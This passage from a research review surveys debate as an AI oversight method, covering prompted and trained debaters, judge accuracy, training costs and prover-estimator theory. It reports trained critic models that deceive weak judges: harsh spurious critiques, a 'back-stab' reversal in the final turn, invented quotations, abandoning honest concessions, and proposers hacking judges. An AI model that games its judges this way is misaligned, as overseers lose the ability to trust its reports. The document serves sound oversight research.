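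Disagreement resolution's lead of almost 13 points over debate is less impressive because debate did no better than chance. One of the two models was always right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would be right half the time. Showing the judge two independent arguments was enough to gain more than half of the lead, and the discussion added about five points. A judge who always believed the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than with disagreement resolution.

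The judge also had almost nothing to decide. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer, right or wrong, in all but two of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, which removes much of the reason for having a judge. They say that a dishonest model would undermine both methods.

Still, the debate result suggests that if a weak judge cannot follow an argument between experts, making the experts argue harder may give it less usable information than two separate explanations. In further tests with one pair of models, cooperation helped the weakest judges most, and debate did slightly better than cooperation with stronger ones. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped only judges who could check what they heard.

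### From helping the judge to training the debaters

Inference-only experiments can show whether existing debaters help a given judge reach better verdicts. They are also good for finding weaknesses in judges before anyone spends money on training. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were swayed by the order of the answers and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. The judges also preferred longer arguments, so the researchers limited argument length. Two years later, the same preference caused DeepMind's first attempts at training a critic to fail.

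Experiments with prompted models cannot show what debaters will learn once they are rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged under the judge's rewards, and the debaters in their experiments had received no such training. Best-of-N sampling is the usual substitute, but it can only select from arguments that the model already tends to write. If a model would use a particular deceptive tactic once in 10,000 attempts, the tactic has about a 1 in 600 chance of appearing among 16 samples. In training, a winning tactic can become more common each time it earns a reward, until the model uses it routinely.

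Training could also undo the conditions under which debate helped. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. In their successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own, but those critics were giving their honest opinion. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge might become less reliable while sounding more convincing, so developers would have to repeat the check throughout training.

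Prompted debates may also underestimate the method. Rebuttals that change no verdicts today might still matter in training, since a debater who expects a rebuttal has a reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about the value of rebuttals in training, because their experiment could not measure it. Roger's proposed test also requires training. It would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it pick its side, and check whether it starts defending answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to make convincing.

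## Evidence from models trained to debate

The experiments-first camp most needs tests that train the debaters, because only training shows which strategies a debate's rewards encourage. In an early report on its own training runs, the NYU Alignment Research Group said that such runs test "whether the debate protocol can withstand optimization pressure", that is, whether debate still favours the truth after the debaters have had thousands of chances to learn what persuades the judge.

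In the mathematics experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported in August 2026, one prompt for Bob, the critic, called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest possible case against Alice. Bob often conceded that Alice was right early in training but rarely did by the end. It then found fault with Alice's solutions in the same way under either prompt, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. Researchers who tested only the prompted model, without training it, would have studied a more honest critic than the one training produced.

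Researchers also have to decide what the training should improve. The NYU Alignment Research Group points out that catching bad outputs from a system that may already be misaligned requires high judge accuracy, even against deliberate deception. If the goal is to make the system itself honest, researchers need to measure proposal accuracy, which is how often the trained model picks the right answer when it is free to choose. The early training experiments could measure only judge accuracy, because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend.

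### Debaters with assigned answers

Anthropic published the first results in 2023. Its debaters, versions of Claude 2, argued about QuALITY stories before a judge that could not see the text. Earlier Claude debaters had failed to engage with their opponents, so each side now gave a single speech without seeing the other's. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, scored each answer, and the difference between the scores became the winner's reward and the loser's penalty. While the debaters trained, Anthropic also trained the judge on the correct answers.

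The debaters learned to win, with later versions generally beating earlier ones. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But these figures average over debaters of many different strengths, so they mainly measure the improvement in the judge. Anthropic found no strong relationship between judge accuracy and the strength of the debaters, and thought this was probably because its models had limited abilities. The judge did much worse when the dishonest debater was the stronger one, although training the judge reduced this problem.

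A year later, Arnesen and colleagues at NYU found a small effect of the kind Anthropic had looked for. They first trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely relative to the worse. To create the pairs, the model wrote two speeches at each of its turns and played out the debate from both. Each speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in the side it argued for.

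Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. The NYU version also takes account of how much better it was, by training the model towards this probability of preferring speech y₀ to speech y₁:

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ[r(y₀) − r(y₁)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability, and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the target is a mild preference of 67%. At 90% and 30%, the target is 98.5%. Small differences in the judge's confidence, which may be noise, therefore influence training less.

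The researchers trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the unmodified model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The judge was far more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

The fully trained debater beat the version that had only imitated transcripts in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. Full training raised the rate at which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

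The two kinds of training seem to have taught different habits. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted fewer, although that decline was barely significant. The researchers then showed the speeches to a different judge, an unmodified GPT-4o. Debaters' win rates with the two judges were closely correlated (0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the original judge.

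The researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. All the consultants had the same training, and the accuracies are averages over every stage of training.

| Method | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
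| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Letting the judge hear and compare both sides accounts for all but two points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Those two points cover everything else, including rebuttal and any benefit of training against an opponent. Rebuttal probably contributed little, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply. In an earlier report, the NYU Alignment Research Group had found no significant difference between one-turn debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38), and predicted that any benefit from debate training would appear only in longer debates or with more capable models. Adding a turn did not produce that benefit, but the prediction about more capable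 models remained to be tested.

### A proposer that chooses its own answer

In 2026, researchers at MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research, trained a debater that could choose what to defend. A proposer wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem from the harder levels of MATH, a public dataset. A critic responded, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, learned the proposer and critic roles through self-play, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge.

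The team compared four ways of training the proposer:

- In consultancy, the judge saw only the proposal. The team expected this to set a floor, because a weak judge would give unreliable rewards that the proposer might learn to exploit. Unlike the usual consultant, this one chose its own answer.
- In a two-turn debate, the judge also saw a critique.
- In a four-turn debate, the proposer could answer the critique, and the critic then had the last word.
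- In training on true answers, the reward came from the answer key and not from a judge. The team expected this to set a ceiling.

Proposal accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both debates scored between the floor and the ceiling, as the team had predicted. With a copy of the Qwen model as judge, the runs differed little. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its decisions.

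The Llama judge, however, became less accurate as the proposals improved. In the four-turn debate its accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, which they call the spurious-critique strategy. In the longer debate, the critic also learned a strategy they call the back-stab, in which it first said that the proposal appeared correct and then declared it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

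A proposer can still learn from a judge that has become so unreliable because the training algorithm compares the proposer's attempts with one another. The proposer attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the eight. A critic that lowers every attempt's score by the same amount does not change their ranking.

Suppose 90% of the proposer's solutions are correct and, after the critic attacks them, the judge accepts 40% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is worse than a coin toss. But a correct solution is four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. If the judge rejected everything, that advantage would disappear and the proposer would stop learning.

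A developer who intends to discard the debate after training might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic and a poor judge, provided that correct proposals keep their lead. The MATS researchers think this position is arguable. It would not satisfy anyone who wanted to use the debates to catch errors after training. It is also risky in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot see whether the lead is shrinking.

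### Patches and their limits

The MATS researchers blame the debate rules for the critic's behaviour. The critic earned a reward only by persuading the judge that the proposal was wrong, so it had no incentive to be honest. It also spoke last in both debates. The same behaviour developed with the stronger Qwen judge, but more slowly. The team expects similar results with other models and tasks under these rules.

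They suggest two changes. The first is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique was spurious. But if the same judge decides whether it was spurious, the critic may be able to fool the judge about this as well. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious, even accurate ones. The second is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from tailoring its final statement to the proposer's, but the critic could still save its attack for that statement, which the proposer never gets to answer.

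The team does not know whether such repairs would produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing. At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and Christiano fixed a series of flaws in human debates and then met one they could not fix, which is a reason for caution. A different protocol designed by theorists might avoid the repairs, but it would also have to hold up in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a very small model on prover-estimator debate, and it fell into degenerate strategies.

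When deciding what to change, the MATS researchers find it useful to separate the starting point of training from the rules that drive it. Prompts and initial weights affect how the debaters behave at the start. The order of turns and the basis for the verdict affect how training changes that behavior, and the researchers expect these rules to matter more the longer training runs. What happened to DeepMind's Honest Broker prompt supports this view.

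The evidence on proposal accuracy is weaker than the evidence of judge hacking. The published curves come from a single random seed, although the researchers say their other runs were consistent with them. The curves also come from one dataset with clear-cut answers, unlike the research questions the researchers hope to use debate for. The researchers say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested what happened without it. The researchers therefore do not claim that debate is better than consultancy, and they call the results "signs-of-life". Judge hacking needs less statistical support because the transcripts show what the critic did.

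### What a training run costs

The argument for experiments first depends on researchers having the resources to try a protocol, see it fail and try again. The MATS team published enough detail to check whether they do. Each training step used 64 problems with eight attempts at each, or 512 debates. A four-turn debate involved six pieces of writing of up to 768 tokens each, including the debaters' private reasoning.

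| Use of tokens | Per debate | Per step of 512 debates | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the weights | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total per step is a little over $2.60, which the team gives as around $2.50, so a run of 100 steps costs about $250. Comparing four set-ups with three repeats of each takes 12 runs and about $3,000, which the researchers warn is easy to spend overnight. Their first budget was too low by almost a factor of ten because it left out the eight attempts per problem. A larger or newer model could easily raise the bill tenfold, to $30,000.

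At these prices a small group can test a new rule in a day, which supports the claim that experiments reveal failures quickly. However, $250 pays for only one run, which isn't enough to separate the effect of a rule from luck. Three runs with a new rule and three without it would cost about $1,500, not counting the researchers' time. Proposal accuracy kept rising while the judge got worse, so a team that watched only its main measure would have missed the problem. People had to read transcripts to explain it.

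### A more stable result at Google DeepMind

The August 2026 experiment by Brown-Cohen and Kenton used nearly the same design with stronger models, harder problems and a word limit on the critic, and its results were more favorable to debate. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Flash Lite was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

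| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. This estimate is imprecise because the 77.3% peak for training on correct answers comes from a single run. If another run had peaked one point higher, the estimate would be 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%. The comparison between debate and the judge alone is more reliable because it uses three runs of one method and four of the other. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

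Performance after the peak matters more in practice, because developers need an answer key to know when to stop training, and they don't have one for the tasks that need oversight. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of the training went to Bob and partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

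Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the contrast with the MATS result partly to task difficulty. The Qwen model had largely mastered the MATH problems before training, both as a solver and as a judge. They believe this led the MATS team to weaken the model artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning. DeepMind's problems left more to learn, since Flash Lite could solve only about two thirds of them and the untrained Alice slightly fewer.

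The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation. DeepMind's critic also won almost every debate until the researchers limited it to 150 words, while the MATS critic could write several hundred. Like the MATS team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton think Bob has the advantage because it can adapt its attack to Alice's solution, while Alice must write something that will survive any attack. They are less concerned about this than the MATS team, because it forces Alice to be exceptionally convincing. No experiment has yet varied problem difficulty, judge strength and critique length separately, so the cause of the contrast remains uncertain.

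### Rebuttals, bad instructions and habits that spread

The DeepMind team also found the clearest sign so far that a rebuttal can be useful in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its verdicts were most reliable when Alice could answer Bob's critique, less reliable with the critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained Alice almost as well as the normal judge did with only a critique. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal, which may be why studies with capable judges have found so little benefit from it.

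In debates in front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Alice's opening solutions still improved. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, though they admit they had hoped for better behaviour in those turns.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began very low, but training brought it back to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. This happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. With the weakened judge, they told Bob to mislead as well. Bob kept making up errors throughout training, yet Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that follows a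 bad instruction may be easier to correct than one that has learned a different goal.

A less reassuring finding came from training on only a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while the model that learned from the judge's verdicts lost far less of its reward. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a model might learn a trick from a fairly small number of questions on which the judge can be fooled, and then use it everywhere.

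The DeepMind experiment may also have made the judge's task harder than debate requires. In the debates that theorists describe, a single false step is enough to decide the outcome. In the experiment, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Even if Bob exposed a faulty step, the answer might still be right, so the judge would have to work out independently whether it was.

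### Does the critic need to learn?

A critic that is kept fixed during training cannot learn to hack the judge, and all of the training could then go into the proposer. The MATS researchers had not tried this, but named it as a control they particularly wanted to see. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that includes one of the MATS project's mentors, studied the question later in 2026 without training any models.

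For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the debates. The main results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. The researchers used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training, which let them strengthen either the proposer or the critic without changing the other.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but be right less often, an effect called judge hacking. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect and raised accuracy. But strengthening the critic made no measurable difference to proposal accuracy on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal helped with the programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

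If that result held in training, most of the benefit of debate would come from having any critic at all, and competition between two improving opponents would add little. Arcadia Alignment does not consider the matter settled, because its main analysis used only 28 problems and its estimates became noisier as the critic became stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit. The method is also not cheap. A full set of debates on one problem took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500, as much as two of the MATS training runs, though the debater was much more capable.

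In DeepMind's preliminary training runs, by contrast, a fixed critic did not help Alice, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton concluded that Bob has to train alongside her. The results may differ because best-of-N sampling starts afresh on every problem, whereas a proposer in training can find an argument that gets past a fixed critic and reuse it on later problems. A critic that is also training may learn to counter that argument.

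Neither result outweighs the other, since DeepMind published no figures for its fixed critics. To settle the question, researchers could train one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a learning one, with the same judge, problems and budget.

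## Evidence from a theoretical protocol built with real models

The critics in those training runs only had to read a solution and respond to it. Theorists had designed more elaborate protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case around a false step that neither side can find. In June 2026, Guan and Hou published the first attempt to train language models on one of these protocols. The models learned very little, and it is not obvious what that implies about the theory.

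### Writing out every step

The theorists' first answer, in 2023, was doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues meant it for tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody can afford to have experts read every draft a model produces in training. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, can go through the steps one by one, which keeps his work manageable and prevents Alice from hiding an error. He then names one step for the judge to check.

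People do not always agree, so in another version Alice gives probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves a study out of her review because its methods look flawed. She has to say how likely a human rater is to agree with leaving it out, for example 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her.

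The number of human judgements grows with the square of the argument's sensitivity to small errors, regardless of the review's length. Even when that sensitivity is 1, the published protocol allows Alice an error of only about 1/600 and requires roughly 20 million judgements to settle one objection. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but any practical version would need much cruder checks.

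The protocol also requires a lot of work from Alice. If she has written a large piece of software, she must document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A very capable system may reach correct conclusions that have no written argument of manageable length, and doubly-efficient debate cannot handle those.

### One debate with numbers

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts and exploring only some of them, but no longer requires Bob to find the false part. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. On average, she gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's score is the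 reverse of hers.

In the earlier example of an obfuscated argument, where one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, Bob can now give the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%. These figures are consistent because he is saying there is one error somewhere. If Alice says 99% is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed, so she averages zero either way.

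An honest Alice can do better. Suppose she claims that a drug works, which is true if at least two of three trials found a benefit, and in fact all three did. Under the corrected rules of July 2026, with a single split and rewards that double at each stage, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says the claim is true, and Bob gives it a probability. A random draw comes out true with that probability, and Alice gets 0.25 points if the draw agrees with her.
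2. Alice says that Bob's figure is too low, and splits the claim into three subclaims, one for each trial.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the trials. If they imply a higher probability for the main claim than he gave before, Alice gets half the difference on average.
4. Alice picks the trial where Bob's figure is furthest from the truth and says that it is too low. The judge checks that trial, and Alice gets the full difference between the truth (100%) and Bob's figure.

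| Bob's strategy | Main claim | Each trial | Alice's average points (stages 1, 3 and 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 100% | 100% | 0.25 + 0 + 0 | 0.25 |
| Lies, then tells the truth | 20% | 100% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 0 | 0.45 |
| Lies throughout | 20% | 29% | 0.05 + 0 + 0.71 | 0.76 |

Bob loses least by being honest. If he lies about the main claim, he must either contradict himself later or lie about something the judge can check. Later rewards are larger so that Alice gains more from exposing him than she lost while he was lying. If Alice had called the true claim false, an honest Bob would have held her reward to zero, so she also does best by telling the truth.

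### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for debates with d rounds of splitting. A truthful Alice can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average against any Bob, where ρ measures how fragile her argument is. Against any given Alice, some Bob can limit her average to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. In equilibrium, Alice therefore gives the right answer to almost every question. The result depends on stability, provability and approximate equilibrium.

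Stability means that small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the main claim. If Bob's figure for every subclaim is off by at most ε, his figure for the main claim can be off by at most ρ times ε. With the three trials, ρ is 1.5 (the example used 2 to keep the numbers round), so errors of 10 percentage points on each trial shift his figure for the main claim by at most 15 points. With the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, and an error of one point on each step is enough to overturn the conclusion.

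Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that a liar still gains nothing on average from an unstable argument. Instability only prevents an honest Alice from proving her case. Beth Barnes, whose team discovered the obfuscation problem, was not very reassured. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol does not solve the original examples. A protocol can easily stop long dishonest arguments if it may also reject long honest ones. A mathematical proof that needs every step would fail the stability condition.

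Alice could make an argument more stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share a faulty data set could all be wrong, and if the judge counts them as independent, safety is at risk as well as usefulness.

Provability means Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. Bob also needs access to the same knowledge, as Irving confirmed when a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't.

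Finally, the players must be close to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy knowing that Bob will then choose his best reply. The theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions if neither player could gain more than 0.01/ρᵈ⁺¹ points by changing strategy. In the drug example, this limit is 0.0025 points. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds of splitting, it falls to about 0.0000024 points, and stability and provability may each fail on only about one question in 400,000. Debate might work under weaker conditions, but no real training run could be shown to meet these.

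The proof also leaves open how to find a good Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth, which requires already knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run" and use it only to show that a Bob of limited size exists, so ordinary training would have to find such a Bob another way. Their bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

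### Training Llama models on the protocol

Brown-Cohen and Irving called a working training setup the biggest empirical question, and warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for training. Guan and Hou tried to build a setup using QuALITY, the story-reading test from earlier debate experiments. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim, the estimator gave probabilities, and the prover chose a subclaim to split further. Once a claim was simple enough, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checked it several times and took a majority vote.

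Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The theorists had advised letting Bob adapt to Alice, so Guan and Hou updated Bob, the estimator, after every batch of debates and Alice, the prover, only after every fifth. They trained the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

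The estimator's scores fell in a somewhat narrower range than those of an untrained one, but they kept fluctuating and did not steadily improve. Its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave figures close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the story.

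Guan and Hou set these results against the assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What they looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is well calibrated | Brier score during training | High variance and no consistent improvement |
| Claims split into stable parts | Whether subclaims fit their parent claims | Subclaims drifted away from their parents |
| Players respond well to each other | The prover's reward and its distance from the original model | Rewards negative or near zero, and almost no movement |
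| The final check is reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

They also write in their abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their results show less than that. If a frozen model would probably have behaved much the same, as they say elsewhere, the prover could hardly have learned to exploit the estimator.

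### What a failed run refutes

The theorem describes what happens in equilibrium if its conditions hold. Several clearly did not hold here, so the results cannot refute it. The table leaves out provability, which may have been the condition least well met, because a model with 1 billion parameters probably could not correctly answer every subclaim about a story of several thousand words. The table's test of stability is also much looser than the theoretical one. Stability concerns how errors in the subclaims affect the main claim, but if a subclaim is unrelated to the main claim, Alice has not made an argument at all.

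In July 2026, a month after the experiment appeared, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The error probably didn't affect the training, since the models came nowhere near an equilibrium under either version.

Apart from the protocol itself, the fault could lie with the implementation, the models or the training method. Each would call for a different test:

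- To check the rules and the code, researchers could score scripted debates without any training. If an honest script does not earn more than a dishonest one, something is wrong with the rewards.
- To check the models, they could prompt a much stronger model to play the prover. If its subclaims make sense, the small models were probably the problem.
- To check the training, they could use the same code and budget to train a model on correct answers alone. If it does not improve on that easier task, its failure at debate says little about debate.

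Guan and Hou planned a comparison of the last kind, and another with an ordinary debate in which an opponent picks the subclaim to attack. But they report only a comparison between trained and untrained versions of prover-estimator debate, so these explanations remain possible.

The implementation differed from the theory in two important ways. In the theoretical game, Bob's reward is the exact opposite of Alice's, whereas this estimator learned from labelled examples and was not rewarded for beating the prover. That should have made its task easier, provided the labels were right. The theoretical Alice also decides whether to call a claim true or false, but this prover had to work with a proposed answer that might be wrong. Its negative rewards are hard to interpret because even a perfect prover should earn little by defending false claims.

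### Whether the failure is structural

Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate, but they claim that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", meaning that larger models or more careful engineering would not be enough to fix them. In their view, a game can have a good equilibrium that models cannot reach when they learn by small adjustments to their weights.

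They describe how the problems could make each other worse. Incoherent subclaims are hard to check, so the checker's labels become noisy. Noisy labels make it harder for the estimator to learn sensible probabilities, and a poor estimator gives the prover little useful feedback on how to split claims better. The 8-billion-parameter model did not escape this loop, which is some evidence that moderately larger models are not enough.

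Their own list of limitations supports the opposite conclusion. They blame small models, limited hardware, debates with few levels, and the lack of direct training in splitting claims. They also call for more advanced models when discussing the sample debate. They did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, as it was designed to do. No example contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the debates were too shallow for most cases where obfuscation is a threat.

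The training schedule is an even simpler explanation for why the prover barely changed. Almost any reward might have left it close to where it started. The 1-billion-parameter prover trained on at most 100 batches with an update after every fifth, so it received about 20 updates, and a penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 batches, or about 24 updates on the same schedule.

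Models can learn from debate rewards in other settings. The critics in the MATS and Google DeepMind experiments changed a great deal during training, though not always for the better. A related method, the prover-verifier game, trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, note that such games make solutions easier to check but less accurate. They propose training one model to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a checkable form. If two goals interfere with each other in training, training for them separately may work better than abandoning the game.

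Guan and Hou recommend something similar for prover-estimator debate. Researchers would first make sure that the final check is reliable on claims with known answers. They would then collect sensible subclaims from an untrained prover and train the estimator on them until its probabilities are accurate. Next, they would train the prover against this fixed estimator, and only then train both together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last. This plan would show at which stage learning breaks down, but it assumes that better engineering might help, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "structural".

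The theory gives more reason for concern than the experiment does. The advantage of honesty is proportional to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so it shrinks with every round of splitting. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, it is about 0.0002 points, in a game where a single check by the judge can be worth up to a full point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, or about 1,000 in this case. Older recursive debate would need about 100,000 with ten subclaims per split. But the lower estimate applies only if Bob already plays well, and nobody has shown that training can produce such a Bob.

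### What each camp can take from it

Researchers who favour experiments can point out that the first attempt to train the protocol came a year after its publication. The attempt immediately showed that small models could not split a claim into sensible parts, an ability the theorem assumes. More work on the proof would not have revealed this. Before the experiment, Barnes was already more excited about making debate work in practice than about further pure theory, but thought a mixture of the two could help.

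Theorists can reply that the run was too weak to test their main prediction. Irving had already complained in 2025 that experiments since the original work on obfuscation were too underpowered to detect it. Barnes suggested running fewer, more careful experiments and setting a high standard for success, such as reaching the right answer almost every time. An experiment meant to show a small improvement over a baseline needs many examples, so researchers can spend little on each one and have to keep it shallow.

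The theory also helped Guan and Hou learn from the failure, because the theorem listed the assumptions they needed to examine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had also suggested checking whether Alice's average reward stays below the level that an honest prover should earn, which would mean that training has not succeeded. A developer could use this as a warning sign on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, provided the estimator plays well and the arguments are as stable as the rules assume.

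Some of the theorists' advice can be used without the full protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended giving the debaters different roles. Google DeepMind's 2026 mathematics experiment did this, although its critic gave no probabilities and neither side split arguments into parts.

Resolution, the nonprofit that puts theory at the centre of its work, accepts the main point behind Guan and Hou's argument. It says debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. It hopes that learning theory and game theory together will show which equilibria training does reach. However, it does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. Its proofs will rest on assumptions about training that someone will still have to check on real models.

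Other theorists would rather avoid the two-player game. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that it may be unrealistic to expect two equally able models, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single untrusted model proves its result to a much weaker verifier. These protocols work for tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If that share is 1%, the version that needs the fewest human judgements uses on the order of 100, however long the task is.

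Training would involve only one model, so it would not have to reach an equilibrium between opponents. But the prover would have to carry out formal procedures from cryptography, which is very different from arguing in ordinary language. The guarantee would also not cover a contract that a single bad clause can ruin, just as the guarantee for prover-estimator debate does not cover fragile arguments. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol of this kind can cover every task, because the verifier has to check every judgement when the result depends on all of them being right.

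## What experiments on today's models cannot show

Guan and Hou's models failed at the basics of prover-estimator debate, so their experiment did not test the protocol on the hidden flaws that theorists had designed it to handle. Irving and other critics think experiments on current models have wider limits. Today's debaters may be too weak to show how stronger ones would behave, and experimenters mostly use questions whose answers they already know. Fixing the failures they see may hide worse ones. A developer also has to decide whether to deploy a system before anyone has seen it in most of the situations it will face.

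### Debaters that cannot sustain an argument

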